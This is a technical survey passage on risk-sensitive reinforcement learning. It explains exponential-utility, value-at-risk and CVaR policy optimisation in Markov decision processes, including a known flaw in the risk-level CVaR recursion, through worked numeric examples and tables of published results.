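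To fix this, they have the network output the logarithm of the exponential value. If x is the network's output and y is the target, the gradient of the squared error still contains the factor eˣ(eˣ − eʸ). Factoring out the larger exponential leaves a term between −1 and 1, which is safe. They then normalise and clip the part they factored out, using the other samples in the same training batch. With these changes, all four settings led to optimal policies.

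The full algorithm is an actor-critic method built on TD3. The standard policy gradient for exponential utility multiplies each episode's contribution by the exponential of its return, which makes the estimates very noisy. Granados and Pacheco derive a gradient for deterministic policies that avoids this factor and uses the critic's action-value estimates.

They tested it on three simulated robots, adding random rewards with mean zero in part of each environment. The agent mostly stayed out of the noisy regions, and its average return was comparable to those of other risk-averse methods. It did better on every task than an earlier actor-critic method for exponential utility. However, the robots could earn just as much reward by moving the other way, so they could avoid the noise without giving up any reward. The results show that the agent responds to risk, but not that it trades risk against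 reward at the rate λ implies.

The algorithm's theory covers undiscounted returns, but the critic's training target multiplies the next value by γ and leaves λ unchanged. This is the same recursion that Thoppe and colleagues study, so the critic approximates the nested criterion. Granados and Pacheco acknowledge that updates may still be unstable in some settings and that λ needs tuning for each task.

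### Exponential utility as a source of candidates

Designers often care about VaR, CVaR or the probability of missing a target, and have no natural way to choose λ. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (Marthe, Bounan and colleagues, 2025) avoids this choice by computing the best policy for every λ from zero down to a chosen limit, then evaluating each policy by the designer's criterion and keeping the one that scores best.

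Entropic value-at-risk (EVaR), a lower bound on both CVaR and VaR, links them to exponential utility. It is exponential utility adjusted by a term that depends only on λ and α, taken at the most favourable λ. The policy with the best EVaR therefore also has the best exponential utility at some λ. An earlier method by Hau, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh tries a grid of λ values and keeps the policy with the best EVaR. If the candidates include that policy, choosing among them directly by VaR or CVaR does at least as well on the measure used.

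There are infinitely many values of λ but only finitely many optimal policies, each optimal over one or more intervals. To find where the intervals end, the algorithm uses a bound on how quickly scores can change. If the best action at λ = 0 leads by ΔU and the possible returns span a range of ΔR, that action stays best at least until λ = −8ΔU/ΔR². Between A and C, the lead is 72 − 50 = 22 and the range is 90, so the algorithm can jump to −0.0217. The true switch from C to A is at about −0.0253. Close to a switch the jumps become tiny, so the algorithm uses a fixed minimum step. In one test with a single decision, the algorithm took 22 evaluations, while a plain grid took 800.

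The main experiment is an inventory problem. A shop with room for ten items decides at each of ten steps how many to order, before it knows the demand. The algorithm found 20 optimal policies. The best had a CVaR of 32.54 at α = 0.05, compared with 32.28 for the policy chosen using EVaR and 31.45 for the one with the highest mean. At α = 0.1 all three had a VaR of 40. Applying the risk measures afresh at every step did worse than maximising the mean.

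The gains were larger for threshold probabilities, but the remaining gap was also larger. The next table gives the number of episodes per million that end with a return at or below a threshold, set as a fraction of the highest achievable mean return.

| Threshold | Policy with the highest mean | Best exponential-utility policy | True optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 111 | 12.6 | 0.63 |
| 0.33 | 424 | 84 | 8.2 |
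| 0.5 | 5,730 | 3,260 | 785 |

The optimal policy also uses the reward collected so far to choose actions. At the lowest threshold, it fails one-twentieth as often as the best exponential-utility policy. Marthe and colleagues explain that rewards in this task vary a lot at every step, so the distance to the target is valuable information. They report that the gap can become insignificant in tasks with sparse rewards, such as reaching a goal near a cliff. They give no true optimum for VaR or CVaR in the inventory problem, so the size of the gap there is unknown.

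The candidates may also leave out the best policy. If A, B and C are the only options, exponential utility with negative λ selects C or A but never B. The method therefore finds A, the best policy for CVaR at α = 0.1. For VaR at the same level it also returns A, which scores 50, although B scores 100.

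## Finding the policy with the best value-at-risk

A Bellman recursion can maximise VaR only if each state includes an extra number, either the reward that the agent still needs to reach a target or the risk level that applies to the rest of the episode. Either number gives an exact method if the transition probabilities are known, and the risk level also gives a form of Q-learning that doesn't require them. Policy gradients for quantiles need no recursion, but they can get stuck at a local optimum.

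### Why the best policy may need memory

Suppose an episode starts in one of two rooms with equal probability. The first room gives a reward of 50 and the second gives nothing, and both lead to a third room. There the agent can take 50 for certain or gamble. The gamble gives 100 with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise. An agent that maximises expected return always gambles, because the gamble's expected reward is 80, which is more than 50 whichever room the episode started in.

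At α = 0.15, always gambling has a VaR of 50, because the return is 0 with probability 0.1 and 50 with probability 0.1. Always taking the certain 50 also has a VaR of 50, because half of the episodes end with that total. A better policy takes the certain 50 after the first room and gambles after the second. Its return is 100 unless the gamble fails, which happens in 10% of episodes, so its VaR is 100.

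A Markov policy can't do this, because the third room is the same whichever room came before it. Choosing at random in the third room doesn't help either, because at least 20% of episodes end below 100 no matter how often the agent gambles.

Long episodes have too many possible histories for us to search all history-dependent policies directly. But the agent in this example only needs to know how much it has collected.

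### Fixing a target and raising it

Xia and Pan turn the search for the highest VaR into a series of searches for the lowest probability of missing a target. This works because a policy's VaR is above a target z exactly when P(X ≤ z) < α. The VaR here is the lower quantile, the smallest x with P(X ≤ x) ≥ α. If z meets that condition, the VaR can't be above z. If z doesn't, no smaller number does either, so the VaR must be above z.

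To find out whether any policy has a VaR above z, we therefore only need to find the policy with the lowest probability of returning z or less. This is easier because that probability is the mean of a variable that equals 1 if the return is at most z and 0 otherwise.

That variable depends on the total return, so the state also has to include the remaining goal g. This starts at z and falls by the amount of each reward. Let Fₖ(s, g) be the lowest possible probability that the rewards from the last k steps add up to g or less. With no steps left, F₀(s, g) is 1 if g is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. Before that,

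Fₖ(s, g) = minₐ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) Fₖ₋₁(s′, g − r(s, a))

where r(s, a) is the reward for taking a in s. This is an ordinary recursion for a mean, so a deterministic rule that looks at the state, the number of steps left and the remaining goal is enough.

Xia and Pan's algorithm is a form of policy iteration:

1. Start with any policy and calculate its VaR, z.
2. Use the recursion to find the policy with the lowest probability of returning z or less.
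3. If that probability is below α, switch to this policy, which has a higher VaR. Calculate its VaR, make that the new z, and go back to step 2.
4. If the probability is α or more, stop. No policy has a VaR above z, so the current policy is optimal.

The VaR rises in every round and can take only finitely many values, so the algorithm always stops.

In the example with the three rooms, suppose the starting policy always takes the certain 50, so z = 50. In the third room, the remaining goal is 0 if the agent came from the first room and 50 if it came from the second. If the goal is 0, the agent should take the certain 50, which exceeds it. If the goal is 50, the agent should gamble, because the certain 50 only equals the goal, which counts as a miss. The probability of a miss is then 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. This is below 0.15, so the new policy is better, and its VaR is 100.

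In the next round z = 100, and the remaining goals are 50 and 100. The agent should gamble to exceed 50, and it can't exceed 100. The lowest probability of a miss is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6, so the algorithm stops and keeps the policy it already has. It should not switch to the policy from this final calculation, which minimises the probability of returning 100 or less by gambling after the first room, but has a VaR of only 50.

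When VaR is defined as the upper quantile, the algorithm is the same except that a probability of exactly α also counts as an improvement. Xia and Pan's method for minimising the VaR of costs is equivalent to this version after a change of sign.

Maximising VaR does not fully determine the agent's behaviour. Once the remaining goal is out of reach, every action misses it with probability 1, so the agent may go on to lose any amount. An agent that is certain to exceed the goal whatever it does also has no reason to earn more. A designer who cares about these situations can break the ties with another criterion, such as the mean.

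### The VaR of a single reward in the long run

For tasks that never end, Xia and Pan maximise the VaR of the reward at a single step, once the process has settled into its long-run behaviour, rather than the VaR of the long-run average reward. If the agent can get from any state to any other, that average tends to be a constant, so its VaR is the same constant.

This case doesn't need a remaining goal. The probability that a reward is at most z is the long-run fraction of steps with such a reward. To minimise it, one can give every state and action whose reward is at most z a cost of 1, give the rest a cost of 0, and minimise the average cost with a standard method. Raising the target in the same rounds as before then leads to the best VaR. A deterministic stationary policy is optimal, provided that under every stationary policy the agent can get from any state to any other and doesn't cycle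 with a fixed period.

This criterion ignores the order of the rewards, so a power supply that fails for one hour in every ten scores the same as one that fails for ten days in every hundred.

Xia and Pan tested the algorithm on random MDPs with α = 0.1 and rewards between 0 and 100. With 100 states and 100 actions, it found the best VaR, 97.4, in 12 seconds. Solving the minimisation problem for every possible target gave the same answer but took 1,573 seconds. With 1,000 states and 1,000 actions, the algorithm took about 22 minutes, and they estimate that trying every target would take 103 days.

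However, trying every target is a weak baseline. The lowest probability of missing a target can't fall as the target rises, so a bisection search would try only about 20 of the 951,511 targets in the largest problem. At the baseline's average of about nine seconds per target, the search would take roughly three minutes.

They also applied the algorithm to a small electricity grid with wind power and a battery, using real wind and demand data. The 1,116 states combine the levels of generation, storage and demand, and the 25 actions set how fast the battery charges or discharges. The reward is the power sold to the main grid at each step, which is negative when the small grid buys power. The best VaR was −1.6 at α = 0.1, −0.6 at α = 0.5 and 0.6 at α = 0.9.

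Xia and Pan describe the grid as maximising VaR at α = 0.9 to depend less on bought power. This is an odd choice, because a VaR of 0.6 at that level means only that the grid sells at least 0.6 about a tenth of the time. It doesn't limit how much the grid buys the rest of the time. The result at α = 0.1 is more informative about dependence, since it shows that even the best policy for that level has to buy 1.6 or more about a tenth of the time.

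### Dividing the risk among the next states

*Quantile Markov Decision Processes* (Li, Zhong and Brandeau, 2017) adds the risk level to the state instead of the remaining goal. Suppose the agent wants a return of at least z and accepts a probability α of falling short. The overall probability of falling short is the average of the probabilities from each state that its next action could lead to, so the agent can accept more risk in one of these states if it accepts less in others.

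Let ℓ(s′) be the risk level that the agent accepts in the next state s′, and let V(s, α) be the best VaR from s at level α. Then

V(s, α) = maxₐ { r(s, a) + max over ℓ of minₛ′ V(s′, ℓ(s′)) }

where the levels have to satisfy

Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) ℓ(s′) ≤ α

The formula takes the minimum over next states because the agent must be able to reach z from each of them at that state's level. Setting a state's level to 1 means accepting guaranteed failure there, which removes the state from the minimum. With discounting, γ multiplies the second term.

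An example from the 2023 paper by Hau and colleagues shows how the division works. An episode starts in state s₁ or s₂ with equal probability and ends after one action. In s₁, action a₁ gives a reward of −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6, while action a₂ gives 0. In s₂, the only action gives 10. The VaR in each state depends on that state's level as follows.

| Level | a₁ in s₁ | a₂ in s₁ | Best in s₁ | s₂ |
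|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | −50 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| From 0.4 up to 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 |

Suppose that α = 0.25 for the whole episode. Both starting states have probability 0.5, so their levels can add up to at most 0.5. If each state gets a level of 0.25, the values are 0 and 10, and the minimum is 0. If s₁ gets 0.5 and s₂ gets 0, the values are 100 and 10, and the minimum is 10. No division does better, because a minimum above 10 would require accepting certain failure in s₂, which has probability 0.5, more than the 0.25 allowed. The best VaR is therefore 10, and the agent takes a₁ in s₁.

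A direct calculation confirms this. With a₁, the return is −50 with probability 0.2, 10 with probability 0.5 and 100 with probability 0.3, so the VaR is 10. With a₂, the return is 0 or 10 with equal probability, so the VaR is 0. An agent that kept the level at 0.25 in s₁ would choose a₂, because a₁ has a VaR of −50 at that level.

Li and colleagues find the best division by starting every level at zero and repeatedly raising the level of whichever next state has the lowest value until that value jumps. In the example, s₁ starts at 0 and s₂ at 10. Raising s₁ to a level of 0.4 uses 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 of the total and lifts its value to 100. Now s₂ has the lowest value, and removing it from the minimum would use another 0.5. The best VaR is therefore 0 for α below 0.2, 10 from 0.2 up to 0.7, and 100 from 0.7 up to 1.

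One run of the recursion thus gives the best VaR for every α. Li and colleagues suggest comparing these values with the quantiles of the policy that has the highest mean. If they are close, a designer gains little by changing the criterion. The best values at different levels may come from different policies, so one policy may not achieve them all. In the example, the value of 0 at low levels requires a₂, while the higher values require a₁. Li and colleagues apply the method to deciding when a patient with HIV should start treatment, a decision that involves both benefits and risks.

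The agent's level changes during the episode and summarises what has happened so far. It falls after good luck, which makes the agent more cautious, and rises after bad luck, which makes the agent bolder. In the three-room example, the level can be 0 after the room that pays 50, and the agent then takes the certain 50. After the room that pays nothing, the level can be 0.3, and the agent gambles.

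### Why the recursion finds the best policy

For a fixed policy, the VaR is the lowest value among the next states, maximised over all ways of dividing the risk. Finding the best policy adds a second maximisation, over policies. The order of the two maximisations doesn't affect the result, so the agent can choose either the policy or the division first.

With the division fixed, each next state has its own level, and the agent can choose what to do in each state separately, so doing better in one never requires doing worse in another. The policy that does best in every state therefore has the highest minimum, which is why the recursion can maximise inside each state. The corresponding formula for CVaR takes a minimum over divisions, and swapping the order of that minimum and a maximum over policies can change the result, so the same recursion can fail for CVaR.

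Choosing actions at random can't improve VaR. If a coin toss decides which of two policies to follow, and the return is less than z with probability at most α, then at least one of the two policies also meets that bound when followed every time. The search therefore only needs to cover deterministic policies, as long as they can depend on the history.

Li and colleagues state their result for the lower quantile, but Hau and colleagues showed in 2023 that the recursion maximises the upper quantile instead. In the two-state example at α = 0.2, the recursion gives 10, which is the best upper quantile and is achieved by a₁. The best lower quantile is 0, achieved by a₂, because a₁ returns −50 with probability exactly 0.2 and so has a lower quantile of −50. Maximising the lower quantile requires the average of the levels to be strictly less than α.

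### The cost of the extra number

Both methods are practical when rewards are integers. If each reward is between 0 and 100 and an episode has 50 steps, there are at most 5,001 possible totals. This limits both the number of remaining goals and the number of jumps in V(s, α) as α changes. Li and colleagues show that the amount of computation then grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

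With arbitrary rewards, the number of possible totals can grow exponentially. One remedy is to scale the rewards up and round them to integers. Another is to store V(s, α) only on a grid of risk levels. Li and colleagues suggest that the grid could have as many as 10,000 levels. Unlike the remaining goal, the risk level always lies between 0 and 1, so longer episodes don't need a wider grid.

A coarse grid can miss the best policy. Suppose that the grid in the two-state example contains only multiples of 0.25. In state s₁, a₁ is worthwhile only at a level of at least 0.4, and the smallest such level on the grid is 0.5. This uses 0.25 of the total, which is more than α = 0.22 allows, so the recursion returns 0. The exact recursion can use a level of 0.4 and returns 10.

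Xia and Pan compared the running time of their method with that of Li and colleagues' method on random MDPs with integer rewards. They varied the number of steps, states and actions and the largest reward, running 12 trials for each setting. Average times were similar, but the running time of Xia and Pan's method varied much less. Its standard deviation, averaged over different numbers of steps, was 1.2, compared with 59.7 for Li and colleagues' method. Xia and Pan conclude that their method is usually more efficient, but these results support a claim about predictability better than one about speed.

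### VaR Q-learning

Dividing the risk exactly requires the transition probabilities, because the limit on the levels weights each next state by its probability. In their 2024 paper, Hau and colleagues remove this requirement by drawing the next risk level at random. Let U be uniform between 0 and 1 and independent of the next state s′. They prove that

V(s, α) = maxₐ VaR_α [ r(s, a) + γ V(s′, U) ]

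where the VaR takes account of the randomness in both s′ and U.

This gives the same values as dividing the risk. For a given next state, V(s′, U) is below z whenever U is below the lowest level at which the agent can reach z from s′. Since U is uniform, the probability of this equals that level. Averaging over next states gives the mean level needed to reach z, and the VaR is the largest z for which this mean is at most α.

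In the two-state example, V(s₁, U) is 0 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6, while V(s₂, U) is always 10. Mixing the two equally gives 0 with probability 0.2, 10 with probability 0.5 and 100 with probability 0.3. The VaR of this mixture at α = 0.25 is 10, as before. No single policy produces this distribution, but each of its quantiles is the best any policy can achieve at that level.

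A learner can now work from observed transitions. It keeps a number Q(s, α, a) for each state, action and risk level on a grid. After the agent takes a in s, receives r and arrives in s′, the learner compares Q(s, α, a) with

r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, u, a′)

for every level u on the grid, which stands in for drawing U at random. Each comparison produces a correction from the pinball loss for level α, as in quantile regression, and the learner applies the average of these corrections. In a task with a fixed number of steps, it keeps a separate table for each number of steps left.

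Because a quantile isn't always unique, the estimates might never converge. To prevent this, Hau and colleagues use a smoothed pinball loss that has only one minimum. They prove that the estimates then converge to the unique solution of the smoothed recursion on the grid, under conditions similar to those for ordinary Q-learning.

The grid also gives a lower bound on the best VaR when every risk level is rounded down to it, and an upper bound when every level is rounded up. An agent that chooses actions using the lower-bound values is guaranteed a VaR at least as high as that bound.

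During an episode, the agent must track its level. After taking an action with value v and receiving a reward r, it still needs (v − r)/γ from the next state. Its new level is the lowest grid level at which the next state's value is at least that much. This uses only the stored values and the observed reward. In the two-state example, the agent needs 10 from its starting state. In s₁ it can expect this only at a level of 0.4 or more, so it takes a₁, while in s₂ a level of 0 is enough. The remaining goal and the risk level therefore record the same information about the past in two ways.

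### Tests on seven tasks

Hau and colleagues tested the method on seven small tasks with 100 steps and γ = 0.9. They first used known transition probabilities and a grid of 4,096 levels. The next table gives the VaR at α = 0.25 over 10,000 episodes for their policy and three others. The first of the three maximises the mean return. The second uses a learned return distribution to choose the action with the best VaR in each state, without changing the level. The third applies VaR afresh at every step.

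| Task | VaR recursion | Highest mean | Best VaR in each state | VaR at every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff walking | −9.11 | −9.72 | −9.20 | −86.10 |
| Inventory 1 | 237.05 | 234.60 | 234.75 | 202.49 |
| Inventory 2 | 968.31 | 957.45 | 953.00 | 953.00 |
| Machine replacement | −2.84 | −2.95 | −18.21 | −20.00 |
| Population | −14,348.60 | −15,077.83 | −14,348.60 | −14,348.60 |
| River swim | 50.0 | 32.8 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
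| Gambler's ruin | 4.78 | 3.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Hau and colleagues write that their algorithm consistently outperforms the others on all the tasks, but the table shows ties on the population and river swim tasks. The gain over maximising the mean is about 1% on the inventory tasks and about 50% on gambler's ruin. Taking the action with the best VaR in each state, without updating the risk level, led to a worse VaR than maximising the mean in machine replacement, gambler's ruin and the second inventory task.

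With 4,096 levels, the bounds agreed to the reported precision on four tasks and differed by less than 0.3% on the inventory tasks. Hau and colleagues also tried grids of 16 and 256 levels, and the gap narrowed as the grid became finer. The policy based on rounding down always scored between the bounds, while the one based on rounding up sometimes scored below the lower bound.

Hau and colleagues tested the learning algorithm separately, with 256 levels. As the number of samples grew, its values approached those from the recursion with known probabilities, and its policy performed about as well as the recursion's. This happened with several amounts of smoothing and with no smoothing, a case the proof doesn't cover. To save computation, they used a single table of values for all time steps instead of the theory's separate table for each number of steps left. All seven tasks are small enough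 for tables, and they leave infinite horizons with continuous states or actions for future work.

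## Finding the policy with the best CVaR

As with VaR, the search for the policy with the best CVaR can add either the remaining goal or the risk level to the state. Adding the remaining goal again gives an exact method. With the risk level, the recursion used in several papers from 2015 onwards can produce a CVaR that no policy achieves, and can choose a worse policy as a result, although the papers claimed it was exact.

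### Fixing a threshold

The exact method starts from the formula that defines CVaR as a maximum over a number z. Searching for the best policy adds a second maximum. The order of two maxima doesn't affect the result, so

max over π of CVaR_α(X) = max over z of { z − (1/α) × min over π of E[(z − X)⁺] }

Call (z − X)⁺, the shortfall below z, the deficit. For a fixed z, the inner problem is to find the policy with the lowest mean deficit. Because this is an ordinary expectation, a recursion works once the state includes the remaining goal g, which again starts at z. Let Dₖ(s, g) be the lowest mean deficit with k steps left. With no steps left, D₀(s, g) is g if g is positive, and 0 otherwise. Before that,

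Dₖ(s, g) = minₐ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) Dₖ₋₁(s′, g − r(s, a))

*Predictive CVaR Q-Learning* (Kim and Min, 2026) credits this approach to Bäuerle and Ott, who showed in 2011 that no history-dependent policy can beat the best policy of this kind. The recursion differs from Xia and Pan's for VaR only at the end of the episode, where theirs counts every miss as 1, regardless of its size.

In the three-room example, the first room pays 50 or nothing with equal probability. The agent then either takes 50 for certain or gambles for 100, which it wins with probability 0.8. The next table gives the best actions for three values of z and the resulting scores at α = 0.5.

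| z | After the room that pays 50 | After the room that pays nothing | Mean deficit | z − (mean deficit)/α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Either action | Take 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 100 | Take 50 | Gamble | 10 | 80 |
| 150 | Gamble | Gamble | 45 | 60 |

The best CVaR is therefore 80. Always gambling has a CVaR of 70 and always taking the certain 50 has a CVaR of 50, so memory helps here as it did for VaR.

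The recursion doesn't depend on α, so the same table of mean deficits works for every risk level. At α = 0.15, the three scores become 50, 33 and −150, so the agent should use z = 50. At α = 0.8, they are 50, 87.5 and 93.75, so the agent should always gamble.

The search only needs to try values of z that are possible returns, because each policy's score is a straight line in z between neighbouring returns. But adjusting z until the score stops improving can miss the best policy. If the agent must choose between policy A, which always returns 50, and policy C, which returns 90 with probability 0.8 and otherwise 0, then at α = 0.4 the higher of the two policies' scores has two peaks as z varies. It reaches 50 at z = 50, drops to about 31, and rises to 45 at z = 90. A search that starts near z = 90 and only accepts improvements would choose C, although A has the higher CVaR.

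The agent's attitude to risk also changes during an episode because it depends on the remaining goal. If even the best possible outcome would not exceed that goal, the deficit is the goal minus the rewards still to come. Minimising the mean deficit is then the same as maximising expected reward, so the agent stops being cautious. When z = 100, it therefore gambles after the room that gives no reward.

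For tasks that never end, a designer can apply CVaR to the reward at a single step in the long run, as Xia and Pan do with VaR. For a fixed z, each step then has its own deficit, (z − r)⁺, so the state doesn't have to include a remaining goal, and any average-reward method can minimise the long-run average deficit.

### CVaR as a limited budget of altered probabilities

In 2015, Chow and colleagues proposed a recursion for CVaR that carries the risk level, whose range is fixed, instead of the remaining goal.

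Their method relies on the definition of CVaR as the lowest mean return an opponent could cause by changing the probabilities of outcomes, if no outcome can become more than 1/α times as likely. In an MDP, the opponent can make these changes one transition at a time. If the current risk level is y, the opponent multiplies the probability of each next state s′ by a factor ξ(s′). No factor can exceed 1/y, and the new probabilities must add up to 1. The risk level in s′ is then y × ξ(s′).

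*On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) describes 1/α as the opponent's budget. The product of the factors along an episode can't exceed 1/α, because the risk level can't rise above 1. At α = 0.1, the opponent can make one unlikely transition ten times as likely, or make each of 20 transitions about 12% more likely. Once the level reaches 1, the budget is used up and the original probabilities apply. The opponent can't introduce a transition whose original probability was zero.

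CVaR therefore also protects against errors in a model's transition probabilities, as long as the errors over the whole episode stay within this budget. With a nested CVaR, the opponent gets a new budget at every step.

For a fixed policy, the opponent's step-by-step choices give the exact CVaR:

CVaR_α(X) = min over ξ of Σₛ′ p(s′) ξ(s′) CVaR_αξ(s′)(X | s′)

This formula comes from Pflug and Pichler. Hau and colleagues give a short proof in their 2023 paper. They start with a weight for every outcome of the episode and add up the weights that belong to each next state. Once these totals are fixed, the opponent can choose the weights within each state separately. Dividing a state's weights by their total turns the limit on each weight into the limit for a CVaR at level αξ(s′).

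When the opponent makes the worst possible changes, the level in a state is the fraction of episodes through that state that belong to the tail. For example, if half of all episodes pass through a state, and these include all of the worst 10%, then the state's level at α = 0.1 is 0.2.

### Where the risk-level recursion goes wrong

Chow and colleagues searched for the best policy by letting the agent choose the best action for every state and risk level inside this recursion. Hau and colleagues used the two-state example from the previous section to show that this isn't valid. In that example, the agent is equally likely to start in s₁ or s₂. In s₁, action a₁ gives −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 otherwise, while a₂ gives 0. State s₂ always gives 10.

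At α = 0.5, the opponent can give s₁ any probability w between 0 and 1, and the level in s₁ is then also w. The mean return after the opponent's changes is

- for a₁, the larger of 10 − 60w and 90w − 50
- for a₂, 10 − 10w

| Probability of s₁ after the change | a₁ | a₂ | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.4 | −14 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

If the agent uses a₁, the opponent does the most harm at w = 0.4, so the CVaR is −14. If the agent uses a₂, the most harmful choice is w = 1 and the CVaR is 0. The best CVaR is therefore 0. The recursion instead takes the better action at each w and then takes the lowest result, which gives 4, a CVaR that no policy has.

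The correct calculation takes the minimum over w for each policy and then the maximum over policies. The recursion reverses this order, which in effect lets the agent see the opponent's choice of w before acting. The agent can use a₂ at w = 0.4 and a₁ at w = 1, so the opponent can't fully exploit the weakness of either action. Moving second can only help the agent, so the recursion can overstate the best CVaR but never understate it. A finer grid of risk levels doesn't remove this error, since the calculation above uses no grid.

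The formula for a fixed policy contains only the minimum, so evaluation requires no swap and is exact. Hau and colleagues suspect this is why earlier papers missed the problem.

The error had spread widely by 2023. Hau and colleagues list several papers that adopted or extended the recursion, and an application to motion planning for automated vehicles. Some of these papers had hinted that the swap might not be valid. Methods that keep track of the reward accumulated so far are unaffected, because they use the maximum over z instead of the opponent's minimum.

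### A better score for a worse policy

An overstated score would matter less if the recursion still found the right policy. Hau and colleagues have a second example where it doesn't. The episode again starts in one of two states with equal probability, and the second state always gives 200. In the first state the agent has three actions:

- The safe action gives 0.
- The medium action gives −100 or 400 with equal probability.
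- The bold action gives −600 with probability 0.25 and 600 with probability 0.75.

The CVaR of the whole episode depends on the action and on α as follows.

| α | Safe | Medium | Bold | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | −100 | −200 | Safe |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50 | 0 | Medium |
| 0.75 | 67 | 100 | 133 | Bold |

At α = 0.5 the medium action is the best, with a CVaR of 50. The recursion returns 100 and chooses the safe or the bold action, which both have a CVaR of 0. It doesn't choose the medium action at any level. Considered from the first state alone, the safe action has a higher CVaR at levels below 0.5, and the bold action does above 0.5. Hau and colleagues also show that the loss can occur at any α between 0 and 1, and that changing the numbers can make it arbitrarily large.

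Godbout and Durand traced the error to the way the chosen policy reacts to the risk level. In this example, the policy takes the safe action if the level in the first state is at most 0.5 and the bold action if it is higher. According to the recursion, the opponent's best choice is to leave the probabilities unchanged, so the level stays at 0.5 and the agent takes the safe action. But the worst case for an agent that takes the safe action is to always start in the first state. To bring that about, the opponent would have to double the probability of that state, which would raise its level to 1, and at that level the policy takes the bold action instead. The recursion therefore leaves out the worst case for the policy that the agent actually follows.

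They prove that the recursion gives the correct value for a policy exactly when some worst-case change to the probabilities produces risk levels along each episode that lead the policy to take the actions it really takes. Such a change always exists if the policy ignores the risk level, but otherwise the value may be too high.

Not every policy that depends on the risk level has this problem. Suppose a policy takes the medium action at levels of 0.5 or more and the safe action below that. The recursion gives this policy a value of 50 at α = 0.5, which is its true CVaR and the best possible CVaR. The search still rejects it, because the recursion incorrectly gives another policy a value of 100.

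A designer who uses such a method can check its result by running the policy and estimating its CVaR from the returns. In this example, the estimate would be close to 0 instead of the predicted 100. This check reveals the error but doesn't identify a better policy.

### One policy for every starting level

The risk-level method was also attractive because a single run seemed to give the best policy for every starting level. The agent would only have to start with a different α and follow the same rule. Godbout and Durand proved that such a rule does not always exist, so no algorithm can always find one.

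The proof uses the three actions above. At α = 0.25 the safe action is best, and the tail, which is the worst quarter of episodes, contains half of those that pass through the first state. At α = 0.5 the medium action is best. The tail contains the quarter of episodes that return −100 and half of those that return 200, so it again includes half of the episodes through the first state. At α = 0.75 the bold action is best. The tail contains the eighth of episodes that return −600, all those that return 200, and another eighth that return 600.

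In all three cases the level in the first state is 0.5, so a rule based only on the state and the level would have to give three different actions for the same input.

Godbout and Durand conclude that designers should train a separate policy for each risk level they care about, and compare this with the threshold method, which they describe as limited to one starting level. That description undersells the threshold method. For α = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, the best values of z in this example are 0, 200 and 600. The remaining goal in the first state is therefore different each time, and a single rule can tell the three cases apart:

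| Remaining goal | Mean deficit, safe | Mean deficit, medium | Mean deficit, bold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 150 |
| 200 | 200 | 150 | 200 |
| 600 | 600 | 450 | 300 |

The lowest deficit picks the right action in every row. Only the choice of z depends on α.

The risk level is still easier to divide into a grid, because its range is the same for every task. Godbout and Durand hope that an exact method for a single starting level can keep this advantage. They leave open whether every history-dependent policy has an equivalent risk-level policy that the recursion scores correctly. They also don't know how to tell whether a score is correct without first computing the policy's worst case over whole episodes.

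### Entropic value-at-risk

The risk-level approach does even worse with entropic value-at-risk (EVaR), a stricter measure than CVaR that limits the total change in the distribution. In 2022, Ni and Lai proposed adapting the CVaR recursion by replacing CVaR with EVaR in every state and adding the limit on the total change. Hau and colleagues showed that this gives wrong values even for a fixed policy.

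In their example, one action leads to two equally likely states, which return 1 and 0. At α = 0.75, EVaR lets the opponent reduce the probability of the better state to about 0.14, which is therefore the true EVaR. In the proposed recursion, the level in each state is α times the factor by which the state's probability changes. Levels can't be above 1, so no probability can grow by more than a factor of 1/α, which is the limit CVaR sets. The probability of the better state then stays at 1/3 or more, and the recursion returns the CVaR, 0.33.

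The corrected version by Hau and colleagues chooses the levels ζ(s) separately from the new probabilities w(s), subject to a shared limit:

Σₛ w(s) [ log(w(s)/p(s)) − log ζ(s) ] ≤ −log α

The first term measures how much the opponent changes the probabilities of the states, and the second measures how much it can still change what happens within them. This evaluates a fixed policy correctly, but as with CVaR, the search for the best policy fails because it swaps the order of a minimum over the opponent's choices and a maximum over policies. The exact alternative is to search over the parameter of exponential utility, which has the same role for EVaR as z has for CVaR.

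### Learning from samples

When the transition probabilities are unknown, Q-learning can run on states that include the remaining goal. The agent's only reward is the negative of the deficit, which it receives at the end of the episode. This works in principle, but most episodes provide little information. At the best z, the return reaches the threshold in roughly a fraction 1 − α of episodes, so at α = 0.1 about nine episodes in ten end with a reward of 0.

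Kim and Min spread this signal over the episode. Let R be the sum of the rewards still to come. Their learner estimates two quantities for each state, remaining goal and action. One is the tail probability L, which is the probability that R is at most g. The other is the tail value M, which is the mean of R × 1(R ≤ g). The mean deficit is gL − M, so the agent chooses the action with the highest M − gL. The two quantities satisfy

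L(s, g, a) = E[ L(s′, g − r, a′) ]

M(s, g, a) = E[ M(s′, g − r, a′) + r × L(s′, g − r, a′) ]

where a′ is the action the policy takes next. The second equation resembles the ordinary Bellman recursion, except that it multiplies each reward by the probability that the episode will end in the tail. If the agent receives a reward of 10 and this probability is 0.2, the reward adds 2 to M immediately.

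With perfect estimates, this gives the same policy as the simpler Q-learning method, which Kim and Min acknowledge also converges under ideal conditions. In practice, its estimates are less noisy, because a probability is easier to estimate than the average size of a few extreme losses, and each reward affects the estimates without waiting for the final outcome. However, the learner has to maintain two sets of estimates and keep updating z.

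The second problem is exploration. A learner that gets its signal only from bad episodes may never learn to do well, a failure called blindness to success. Kim and Min therefore vary the agent's starting goal as well as its actions. For each episode, the agent draws the goal from a normal distribution around the current best z, so it takes more risk in some episodes than in others. The spread of the distribution shrinks to zero during training. Every recorded transition also updates the estimates for a grid of possible goals, since changing z only shifts the remaining goal. Periodically, the learner switches to the z with the highest estimated score.

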